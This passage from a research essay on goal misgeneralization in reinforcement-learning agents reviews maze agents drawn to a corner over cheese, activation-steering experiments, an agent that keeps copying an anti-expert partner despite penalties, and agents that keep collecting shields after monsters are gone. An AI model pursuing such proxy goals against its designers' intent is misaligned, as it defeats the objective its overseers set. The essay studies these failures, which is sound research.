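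The added total had a positive coefficient, 1.099. Since $d_c$ is already in the regression, a longer total can only mean a longer walk to the corner, so the agent goes for the cheese more often when the corner is further away. A fixed utility with discounting predicts this. Peli and Alex dismiss positive coefficients like this one as matching no intuitive mechanism, but a commenter on the first write-up explained a similar one as a matter of least effort. Though the correlations make the coefficient uncertain, path length probably does influence the agent as the fixed-objective reading expects, but so does something that a simple version of that reading can't explain.

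Hand-edited mazes also provide evidence that path length matters. When Peli and Alex lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became less likely to take its first step towards the cheese. This effect is stronger than one would expect from training, because with the training discount of 0.999 per step, ten extra steps reduce the value of a prize by only 1%.

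### The other networks

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-distance regression on networks 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. Their method sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

| Distance | Range of coefficients | Networks with a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | −2.286 to −1.212 | 13 of 13 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.606 to −0.276 | 13 of 13 |
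| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.745 to 0.150 | 9 of 13 |

The first two effects appear in every network. The third is zero in networks 3, 11 and 12, close to zero in 10 and 13, and positive in 14. These results and the second batch both suggest that the cheese's position relative to the corner matters, while its visual closeness to the agent may not.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Peli and Alex describe their analysis as non-rigorous. They chose the features after watching videos of the agent, and their statistics consultant knew of no easy rigorous method. One of the researchers plotted success against the cheese's position relative to the corner and found a clear but non-linear relationship, which he noted was no direct evidence of causation. Large offsets occur only in large mazes, so maze size could explain some of the relationship.

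### A fixed utility that might fit

The argument from path length doesn't rule out Peli and Alex's more sophisticated utility function. That function rewards the agent for reaching the cheese and for every turn it spends near the top-right corner, and under it the episode continues after the agent reaches the cheese.

It is worth working out what this agent would do at a decision square. Let $v(s)$ be the value of a turn spent on square $s$, and let $V$ be the total discounted value of going straight to the corner and staying there. A detour to the cheese and back takes $2d_c$ turns. If the cheese is worth $u_c$, the agent should make the detour when

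$$\gamma^{d_c}u_c > \sum_{t=0}^{2d_c-1}\gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)V - v(s_t)\big].$$

The term $(1-\gamma)V$ is the average value per turn of going to the corner, with later turns counting for less. Each turn of the detour therefore loses the agent the difference between that average and the value of its current square. A longer detour usually loses more because it takes more turns, and a detour far from the corner loses more because each turn is worth less.

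With suitable numbers, this utility reproduces the two detours. Suppose the average is 1 and the cheese is worth 2, and ignore discounting over these few steps. If squares near the corner are worth 0.8 per turn, a four-square detour takes eight turns and loses the agent $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, so the agent makes it. If squares far from the corner are worth 0.2 per turn, a two-square detour takes four turns and loses the agent $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, so the agent does not make it. The numbers are invented, and a value that dropped more sharply near the corner could reverse the result. But one fixed objective can produce both effects that hold up across the networks. It does not predict the effect of visual closeness to the decision square, which did not hold up.

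This makes it a more serious rival than Peli and Alex's scepticism suggests, though some of the agent's behaviour does count against it. An agent that gains value by being near the top-right corner should get as close to it as possible, but in one of Mini and colleagues' mazes, the agent settled towards the bottom right. A path to the top right was open, since the agent went all the way there in the same maze after the researchers altered its network's activity.

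A better test would fit the utility's few parameters on some mazes, then predict the agent's moves on every square of other mazes. No one has published this test or a count of reversals beyond the decision square. Peli and Alex weakly suspect that the agent's priorities change with its position in the maze.

### Would a better agent just go for the cheese?

A commenter on Peli and Alex's post thought the network was too weak to show how more capable agents make decisions. The commenter predicted that, as agents improve, "it seeks cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than a set of context-dependent influences. The three distances help predict behaviour only while the agent sometimes misses the cheese, which the commenter considered a narrow and artificial condition.

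Alex replied that the network was strong enough for the task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. They discussed a bet on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that also learns a model of its surroundings. The commenter offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent with the same training would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a one in five chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Alex would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Neither reported running the experiment.

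Results from the 15 networks partly support the commenter, since agents trained with a larger training region go to the cheese more often. The commenter correctly guessed that network 15 would get the cheese in more than 95% of test mazes. But this improvement came from more varied training, with the same network design and learning method, so it doesn't show that a more capable learner would have found the right goal from the original mazes. The remaining misses also follow a pattern, since the cheese's distance from the corner has a negative coefficient in network 15 as well.

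If an agent always went to the cheese, it would have one goal, the intended one, in every context, and the two readings would no longer conflict. The commenter's prediction is therefore about how long the binding reading will be useful, not whether it describes this agent correctly.

### How much better a context rule predicts

Published accuracies allow a rough comparison of two rules. The path-length rule uses only the number of steps to the cheese, which is the best single predictor available to an agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner. It predicts the outcome correctly in 75.4% of mazes. The context rule uses all three distances and is correct in 82.4%, while always guessing "cheese" is correct in about 71%.

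The comparison is slightly unfair to the path-length rule, which should also use the number of steps to the corner. Nobody has reported the accuracy of a rule that uses only the two step counts. Adding the steps to the corner improved the three-distance rule by 1.7 points, so it might improve the path-length rule by a similar amount. The context rule's advantage is therefore probably between five and seven points.

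Some of the remaining mistakes may be unavoidable. The agent's moves are partly random, and Mini and colleagues ran it only once in each maze, so the data can't show how many outcomes depended on chance and how many on features nobody measured.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout (Alex's forum name) asked readers to predict in advance whether the agent would turn out to have a single objective, several context-dependent goals, or something stranger. Of the four who gave a probability for a single objective, one put it at 80% and three at 10% or less. Two of those three thought something stranger was most likely. One reader was 90% confident that the agent would favour cheese a short straight-line distance from the corner, but only 70% confident that it would favour cheese close to the decision square, which matches the relative strength of the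 two effects. With so few forecasters, this is only slight evidence for either reading.

For this agent, the binding reading predicts behaviour better than a fixed utility over two destinations. It has no demonstrated advantage over a utility that rewards time spent near the corner, because nobody has scored the two on the same mazes. The context rule also looks less like a switch than the term "goal selector" suggests. Peli and Alex found that the agent's chance of reaching the cheese falls gradually with distance, rather than dropping at a threshold of about five squares, as one reader had guessed. If context does set the goal, it probably shifts the balance between several influences.

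## Inside the maze network: is there a part that selects the goal?

If context shifts a balance between several influences, those influences must be somewhere in the network. The strongest evidence for the binding reading would be activity that represents the cheese as a goal, other activity that represents the corner, and a third part that selects between them. The reading doesn't require a separate selector, but one that researchers could find and alter would be much stronger evidence than a regression.

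### Channels that track the cheese

The network takes in the maze as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and passes it through 15 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. These numbers, called activations, record how strongly each part of the maze matches the filter's pattern. One channel might have high activations along walls, another along corridors. The final layers turn the last set of channels into a probability for each move.

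Mini and colleagues examined a point about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. When they moved the cheese around, a patch of high activation moved with it in 11 of the 128 channels.

To find out whether the rest of the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers resampled them by running the network on one maze, replacing the channels' values with those from a different maze, and letting the later layers finish the calculation. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

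So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else. Another check, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Resampling the 11 channels shifted the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's position matters only for the chosen channels, as it should, but Mini and colleagues had expected a bigger gap.

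In some of their examples, the agent went to the spot where the swapped-in values placed the cheese if that spot was near the top-right corner, and ignored it if it was far from the corner. The walls and the real cheese were the same in both cases, so the position recorded in these channels affects whether the agent goes for the cheese as well as where it looks for it. This is experimental support for the behavioural regressions, although moving the apparent cheese also changes the length of the route to it.

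### Knowing where the cheese is

A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55, one of the 11, as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. The objection matters because an agent with a fixed utility over the cheese and the corner would need that information too. Networks often carry such information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), classifiers trained on a language model's activations located the goal in a grid to within two squares on average, even in 15 by 15 grids. This result doesn't show how the model would choose between two goals.

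Alex replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the calculation draws the agent to the cheese, and that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that aren't themselves motivations. That's a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't favour either reading.

Differences among the 11 channels give the binding reading more support. Raising an activation in channel 88 or channel 55 has much the same effect, while channel 42 seems to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze. One of the researchers suggested that each channel enables a slightly different calculation, which favours the cheese under slightly different conditions. If that is right, many parts of the network help select the goal. But the team didn't know how the later layers use any of these channels. Setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese,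 so no single channel is essential.

### Steering the agent with a false cheese

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest route to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. At a probability of 0.65 per move, the agent has only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

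The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The unedited agent rarely visits those squares either, so Mini and colleagues also compared each score with the score before the edit. On average, the edit made the agent more likely to reach the target square at every distance from the route. This looks more like an extra pull toward the target competing with the pull toward the corner than a switch between two goals. But a switch that flips at a different distance in each maze would also produce a gradual decline in the average.

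### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another experiment altered all 32,768 activations at once. Let $A(m, \text{cheese})$ be the activations in maze $m$ with the agent on its starting square, and $A(m, \varnothing)$ the activations in the same maze without cheese. The cheese vector is the difference,

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, \text{cheese}) - A(m, \varnothing).$$

Mini and colleagues subtracted this vector from the network's activations on every square the agent might visit. Over 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent instead, so subtracting the vector doesn't just disrupt the network.

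Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. One explanation is that the vector means "there is cheese at this spot", so subtracting it would hide the cheese and adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected. This fits the finding that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the agent with the vector subtracted behaved differently from an agent in a maze without cheese.

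An agent that can't detect the cheese should head for the corner on either reading, but the result does show that the tendency to go there persists without the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same with a maze network from Langosco and colleagues' study. In a maze with no cheese, the network moved up with a probability of more than 80%. When the route to the corner began with a step to the left, it chose left with a probability of 96%, even though it could have gone up, so it wasn't just favoring upward moves.

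Alex Turner then looked for a vector that would draw the agent more strongly to the top-right corner. The agent is more drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore computed the vector as the activations from a maze with such a path minus the activations from the same maze without it. Adding this top-right vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, including in the maze where it had otherwise settled towards the bottom right. A vector from one maze often worked in another. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared.

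Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, which Turner couldn't explain. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. If so, that priority is the closest thing anyone has found to a setting that a goal selector could adjust. But the vector might instead carry the information that a path to the extreme corner is open, much as the cheese vector carries information about cheese. That would explain why subtracting it does so little, since most mazes have no such path and therefore no such information to remove. A vector from a small maze also drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. This is easier to explain if the vector partly encodes a place, because a small maze's corner lies nearer the middle of the image.

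### A channel for "go up"

A separate study of the same network worked backwards from the moves. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began with a step up in one and a step right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer had very different activations in the two mazes. The researcher then rotated both mazes and added up the channel's activations in each version. The total was above 35 when the route to the cheese led up and no more than about 10 when it led another way. Other channels play the same role for other directions.

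In mazes like those in training, when the total was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up. In other mazes, it was often the corner that was up, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73, which signals "go right", followed the same pattern. When its signal was strong at a decision square in an unfamiliar maze, the agent went right 98% of the time, but only about a third of those moves led towards the cheese. The contrast with training is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

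To test whether channel 121 causes these moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes, each 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. Of all the mazes, 15.7% changed from failure to success and 3.5% from success to failure.

So the channel does push the agent upwards, but that alone doesn't show what goal the agent has. The route to the bottom-right corner rarely requires an upward move, while the route to the top-right corner requires many. Weakening any upward push would therefore help in these mazes, whether the push came from a fixed objective or from a bad choice of goal.

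The channel was less likely to point to the cheese when the cheese was further from the top-right corner, and the agent was also less likely to choose the cheese in those cases. Part of the choice between cheese and corner has therefore been made by the time the network reaches the last convolutional layer, before it adds up the directions. If there is a selector, at least part of it must come before that addition.

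*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that the cheese's proximity has the most influence in later layers, particularly the layer before the critic's output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the network selecting its goal in an earlier layer. Nearby cheese should raise the critic's estimate of future reward, so a strong effect just before the critic's output may have little to do with how the actor picks a destination.

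### No goals, only signals that add up

The channel 121 study suggests a third view, on which the agent has neither a fixed objective nor a goal selector. It has many signals that each push for a direction, and the last layers add them up. If $f_i(x)$ is the strength of signal $i$ when the network sees image $x$, and $w_{ai}$ is how strongly that signal pushes for action $a$, then

$$z_a = \sum_i w_{ai} f_i(x), \qquad \pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

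The real network has another layer between the channels and the moves, so this is a simplification.

Suppose that at a decision square, the signals for the cheese's direction add up to 2 and those for the corner's direction add up to 1.5. Ignoring other moves, the agent turns towards the cheese with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. If the cheese is further away and its signals add up to only 1, the probability falls to 38%. The agent's preference changes gradually, as it does in the behavioural data, although no part of the calculation represents or chooses a goal.

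This view also explains why the agent occasionally gets stuck somewhere other than the cheese or the corner, since conflicting pushes can cancel out. It fits the way the two vectors combine and how hard the agent is to disable. When the researcher set 16 direction channels to zero in one maze, the action probabilities changed a lot, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese.

The researcher's guess about the cause, which they call a wild one, is that the agent first learned to go to the top right and then started learning to go to the cheese. Training would then have stopped once the agent reached the cheese almost every time, before it had lost the old tendency.

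A result from Trim and Grayston also fits summed signals better than two simple fixed utilities, though it comes from only one maze. They placed the agent in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. An agent that wanted both prizes should have gone back for the cheese, and one that valued time near the corner should have stayed. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. If this network trained with the cheese in a block around the corner, it may have learned this behaviour because an agent that reached the corner before finding the cheese needed to step away and look nearby.

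The third view predicts little until someone works out what each signal responds to, whereas saying that the network goes to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner already predicts a good deal in new mazes. The signals also aren't simple reflexes. Channel 121 responds when a single wall changes because that wall changes the route, so the earlier layers must have computed something about where the corridors lead.

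Goals and summed signals can also describe the same network at different levels. If one group of signals consistently leads to the cheese and another to the corner, and context changes the strength of each group, their sum is a blend of two goals. The cheese vector suggests that such groups exist, because the agent still reaches the corner when the vector removes the influence of the cheese. Channel 121 doesn't belong to either group, since it can push the agent towards either destination.

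### Agents with more targets

A part that selects the goal might be easier to find in an agent that must pursue several targets in turn. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied an agent trained on the Procgen game Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that block its way to a gem. The trained agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time even in a maze with no locks.

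The same channels in this network respond to all four targets, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. The agent could still navigate the maze after these changes.

The study also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer:

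| Layer | Accuracy for current target | Accuracy for direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Third convolutional | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Fourth convolutional | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |

Information about the target peaks before information about the direction, as it would in a policy that first set its goal from the context and then worked out how to reach it. But in ordinary levels the current target is the next item in a fixed sequence, so a probe could identify it by detecting which keys are left.

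The steering results are ambiguous too. Setting activations to zero in some regions of the maze made the agent avoid those regions, whatever they contained. The mechanism seems to mark places worth visiting rather than identify a goal. The study also acknowledges that large shifts in activations may affect the agent in ways that never occur in normal play.

Other agents do more than add up local signals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of a line of work on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. According to *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, this work found that the agent plans far ahead by searching in two directions, although nobody built a planner into it. The agent has a memory and can refine a plan over several computation steps. The maze agent has no memory, and its convolutional network is poorly suited to search,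 so summed signals are a more natural description of it than of the Sokoban agent.

### What it would take to find a selector

No one has isolated a separate goal selector in the maze network. The experiments have changed the network's representation of where the cheese is, strengthened the agent's tendency to go to the corner, or weakened its tendency to move in one direction. Each of these can change the agent's destination without altering a part that chooses between goals.

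A more decisive experiment would copy activations from runs where the agent chooses the cheese into runs where it chooses the corner. The agent should then walk to the cheese in the new maze, even when it lies far from the corner, and copying in the other direction should send the agent to the corner. The same set of activations would have to work across many layouts, to rule out that it carries the old cheese's position or a preferred direction. If a small set passed this test, it would be a good candidate for a goal selector. If only very large sets passed, the choice would probably be spread across the network, and "goal selector" would be a summary of how the network's parts interact.

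## Cultural transmission: agents that take their goal from a partner

A maze agent could do well in every maze with one fixed destination, the cheese. In the cultural-transmission case, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, so it needs a way to work out where to go. The two readings differ over what went wrong when it did this badly.

### A hidden order

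*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) sets its task in GoalCycle3D, a simulated 3D world. GoalCycle3D is based on GoalCycle, a flat gridworld from *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

At the start of each episode, a program places the spheres and draws a cyclic order at random, which the agent never sees. The agent always gets +1 for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gets +1 for entering the right next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one, and after a mistake it continues as if the wrong sphere were its first. Following the cycle backwards gives the same rewards, so with $n$ spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

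During training, the agent often has a partner, a scripted bot that knows the order and follows it. The partner disappears and reappears at random within an episode, so the agent does better if it remembers what it saw. The agent gets no reward for staying near the partner, but training also makes its network predict where the partner is. Bhoopchand and colleagues call their best agent MEDAL-ADR, after the parts of its training: memory, an expert partner, dropout of that partner, an "attention loss" (the prediction task) and automatic domain randomisation, which makes the worlds harder as the agent improves.

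The agent can infer the correct order from the partner's path or from its own reward, which the network receives as an input at every step. In the notation of the binding reading, the intended selector $h^*(c)$ picks the rewarded order. A selector that picks the partner's order would do equally well whenever the partner is present in training, because the partner always followed the rewarded order.

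### How the agent came to rely on its partner

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure how much an agent gains from its partner with

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\rm full} + A_{\rm half} - 2A_{\rm solo}}{2E}.$$

Here $E$ is the partner's score, and the other three terms are the agent's scores when the partner stays for the whole episode ($A_{\rm full}$), for the first half ($A_{\rm half}$) or not at all ($A_{\rm solo}$). The formula gives about 0 for an agent that ignores its partner. It gives $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$ for an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, because that agent matches the partner's score when the partner stays throughout and gets half of it when the partner leaves halfway. It gives about 1 for an agent that also remembers the order.

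In one experiment, an agent trained in a small, empty world with four spheres. Its cultural transmission metric (CT) rose to 0.75, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT later fell back towards 0, although the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent was trying out orders of the spheres by itself, using its rewards to find the right one, and going round them more efficiently than the bot. So an agent in this world can learn to use the reward cue.

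MEDAL-ADR's training prevented it from reaching that stage. The program expanded the range of worlds when CT exceeded 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains that the team wanted learning from the partner to remain better than acting independently. MEDAL-ADR cannot solve the task when it is alone from the start of an episode.

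### The anti-expert test

Shah and colleagues paired the trained MEDAL-ADR agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always heads for a wrong next sphere. They used worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres, kept the partner present throughout, and ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner. The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below the 0 or 1 that acting randomly or doing nothing usually earns.

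The bot that knows the order averaged 23.5 points in a flat five-sphere world of the same size. An anti-expert that made as many visits would gain a point for the first and lose one for each of the others, finishing a little below −20. Shah and colleagues' worlds had obstacles, which slow movement, so the agent's losses there were probably smaller.

The penalties contain enough information to work out the right order. If that order is A, B, C, D, E, then five of the ten pairs of spheres are neighbours in the cycle and five are not. An anti-expert that follows the order A, C, E, B, D travels between all five non-neighbouring pairs in one lap. An agent that kept track of its penalties could rule those pairs out, and the remaining five pairs make up the right cycle.

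One objection is that the agent lacks a skill. It can't find the order without a good partner, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that it could learn to do so with a little tuning. Nobody has measured how much tuning it would need. But the agent could have done better without finding the order if it had stopped entering spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained another agent with no partner, and it learned to avoid the spheres. MEDAL-ADR instead used its navigation skill to collect penalties, so a missing ability to experiment can't fully explain its behavior.

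### After the partner leaves

Shah and colleagues kept the anti-expert in view, so their test can't show what the agent does without it. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested this with a good partner, running episodes of ten 900-step stretches and removing the partner after the first. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several stretches, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also remember a route from recordings of a human player, though all the recordings came from one team member. An agent trained with a partner always present could not continue once the partner left.

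In a further test of 1,000 trials, the partner demonstrated one direction or the other round the cycle, and every correct lap the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. The two directions give the same reward and are equally difficult, so the partner's path, rather than reward or effort, explains the agent's choice.

The agent also repeats bad demonstrations. In one episode, the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order for the first half and then disappeared, and the agent continued in the wrong order. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes another episode in which the partner followed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent switched too, even though it had been earning rewards for the right order. These are plots of single episodes, so they show that the agent can behave this way but not how often it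 does.

It is also unclear whether the agent remembers a route through particular places or a sequence of colours. When the team added noise to the partner's movements, the agent could still work out and recall the best path until the noise exceeded 30%, even though it had never met a noisy partner in training. It evidently doesn't copy the partner's every movement, but it could still be remembering a smoothed version of the route. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves while keeping the colour order the same. The agent would then go to the old places if it remembered the route, and to the new ones if it remembered the order.

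### Neurons for the partner and the spheres

To find neurons that track the partner, the team trained a classifier to tell from the 512 neurons in the agent's memory whether the partner was present. A few "social neurons" accounted for more than 90% of the classifier's weight. When the team replaced neurons with random values, they measured the effect on the classifier, not on the agent's route, so the result shows where the network stores this information but not how the agent uses it. Social neurons don't favour either reading, because any agent that copies a partner needs to detect the partner, and training rewarded the network for predicting the partner's position.

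A second, more relevant finding is that one "goal neuron" becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere and stays active while it is inside, whether or not the sphere gives a reward. A penalty weakens this activity when the agent is alone, but not when the partner is present. The team suspects that the neuron signals an expected reward. If so, the network does register penalties, but the partner's presence stops them from lowering the expected reward. That is roughly what the binding reading would predict if context determined which cue the agent relies on.

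The evidence comes from one neuron in a few example episodes, and nobody has altered that neuron to see whether the agent's behavior changes. The neuron's name is also a little misleading, because its activity doesn't indicate which order the agent is pursuing. A goal selector would have to produce that information, and the team did not report a neuron that carries it.

### One aim or a wrong cue?

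On DeepMind's blog, Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", where the red agent is the partner. Their paper describes it as "imitate demonstration". The two descriptions imply the same behavior while the partner is present, but not after it leaves.

| Description of the agent | While the anti-expert is present | After it leaves | As penalties mount |
|---|---|---|---|
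| Follows the partner | follows | has nobody to follow | no change |
| Repeats the order shown | follows | repeats the wrong order | no change |
| Seeks reward and trusts the partner at first | follows at first | repeats the wrong order at first | looks for another order |

"Follows the partner" describes the agent trained without dropout well, because that agent fails when left alone. It doesn't fit MEDAL-ADR, which continues the route without its partner. "Repeats the order shown" fits all the published results for MEDAL-ADR, provided that a new demonstration replaces an old one.

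The last row is the hybrid view, with reward as the higher aim. On this view, the agent should quickly stop trusting a bad partner, even if, as a defender could say, it had good reason for trust because partners had always been right. Suppose the agent starts with odds of a million to one that the partner is right, and that following a good partner still leads to an accidental penalty on one visit in ten. With an anti-expert, every visit after the first brings a penalty, so each penalty multiplies the odds of a bad partner by ten. After six penalties the odds are even, and after seven they are ten to one against the partner. The agent would reach that point before the end of its second lap.

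Only an agent that assigned zero probability to bad partners would keep following one forever. Training may have produced something like this. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the trained network as approximately Bayes-optimal at learning from its partner, meaning that it makes nearly the best use of the evidence it receives. But that standard applies to the situations in training, where bad partners never occurred, so an agent could meet it and still respond to an anti-expert in any way. Measuring how often the agent follows its partner after one, five or twenty penalties would help. A gradual decline would suggest that its trust weakens, while no decline would be strong evidence against the hybrid.

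An agent that "repeats the order shown" could have a single fixed aim, copying, or it could be able to pursue any order and take the current one from the wrong cue. The results so far don't decide between the two readings, since any rule for selecting a goal can be rewritten as a single reward. The wrong-cue reading is more useful in practice because it separates the part that works (navigating and remembering a sequence) from the part that needs repair. It would gain support if some feature of the situation changed how much the agent relied on its partner.

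The goal neuron suggests a testable prediction. If penalties register more strongly when the agent is alone, it should give up a wrong order sooner after the partner leaves than while the partner is there. Memory also fades, so researchers would need to measure how long the agent keeps to a correct order when alone. If it abandons both orders equally fast, it is only forgetting. If it abandons the wrong one sooner, penalties are having an effect that the partner's presence had suppressed, and "repeats the order shown" is an incomplete description of the agent's behavior.

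### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose fixing the problem by training the agent with a range of partners, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own. The agent could then learn whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues cite this proposal as an example of more diverse training data.

An earlier experiment in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* placed learners with two experts and two agents that moved at random. The learners still did better than the baselines, so the random agents didn't mislead them. But an agent can recognise random movement just by watching, whereas an anti-expert moves as purposefully as a good partner and can be identified only from the rewards.

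Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) came closer to the proposed remedy in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They gave learning agents a partner that knew the answer but made mistakes. They caused these mistakes by corrupting the partner's information, so it still moved with a purpose. They also hid the partner more and more often during each episode, until the agent had to act alone.

In one task, agents had to predict a hidden sequence of digits. After training, each new generation of agents watched the best agent from the previous one, and later generations outscored the flawed partners from training. Agents that could only copy would not have improved this way. Agents did worse if their training partners had been too accurate, which Cook and colleagues attribute to copying too much. If the partners had been too random, the agents didn't learn to use a partner at all.

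The second task, Goal Sequence, is a gridworld adapted from GoalCycle in which the agent visits goals in a hidden, non-repeating order. The best training partners were more accurate than in the first task, though still imperfect, probably because finding and following another agent is harder to learn. Performance usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the partner was mostly or entirely hidden, so the agents still relied on it somewhat too much.

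These results support the idea that MEDAL-ADR copies blindly because its partners were too good, but they don't establish that training with noisy partners would prevent blind copying. A partner that makes occasional mistakes is still worth copying most of the time, so an agent can learn to correct small errors without learning to reject a partner altogether. To test whether an agent has learned to reject bad partners, researchers could train it with some partners that are always right and others that are always wrong, give the two kinds different colours, and then swap the colours. An agent that judged partners by its own rewards would soon adjust, whereas one that had learned to trust a colour would follow the wrong partners.

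## Cases where the agent drops a condition on its goal

MEDAL-ADR's partners were always right in training, so it never had to learn when to stop copying them. Other agents also should have pursued a goal only under certain conditions, but those conditions almost always held in training.

### Shields without monsters

Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 each time it meets a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and how many shields it has. It should focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

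Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents rarely had a reason to stop collecting shields during training. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random. The 25-step agents kept collecting them and ate fewer apples.

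Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would have worked in the short episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. They place the 25-step agents between these two ends because those agents collected fewer shields than pure shield-seekers would, but more than the 200-step agents did. But their summary of the case gives the goal as "Collect apples and shields", with no condition.

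In a reply that appears in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah recalled that the team had to adjust the experiment's setup quite a bit before the results were relatively clean.

### Would fixed weights predict the same result?

The intermediate result could mean that the agent learned part of the condition, so that it values shields less when there are no monsters but still values them somewhat. A fixed weighting of apples and shields can explain it too. Let an apple be worth 1 and let the agent value a shield at a constant $v$ for its own sake. A shield also protects the agent, so its total value is

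$$v + p(m, k),$$

where $p(m,k)$ is the loss that one more shield should prevent when there are $m$ monsters and the agent already has $k$ shields. Without monsters, $p$ is zero.

Suppose $v = 0.4$ and $p = 0.8$ when there are several monsters. A shield is then worth 1.2 with monsters, which is more than an apple, but only 0.4 without them. After the monsters have gone, if the agent goes for the item with the most value per step, it will still choose a shield two steps away over an apple six steps away, but not a shield four steps away. It therefore collects more shields than it should but fewer than a pure shield-seeker, just as the 25-step agents did.

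The averages may also hide differences between agents. Shah and colleagues averaged over eight training runs for each episode length. If some agents had learned the whole condition and others none of it, the average would again fall in the middle. The limit of ten shields could have a similar effect if agents turn to apples once they can't carry more shields.

A test could separate the two explanations by giving an agent nine shields and leaving a single monster on the grid. A tenth shield would offer almost no extra protection, so an agent with fixed weights would make nearly the same choices as with no monsters. An agent that wants shields whenever it sees a monster would choose them more often than with no monsters. The test isn't perfect, because an agent trained on short episodes may never have learned that a tenth shield is nearly useless.

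### A condition measured at each stage

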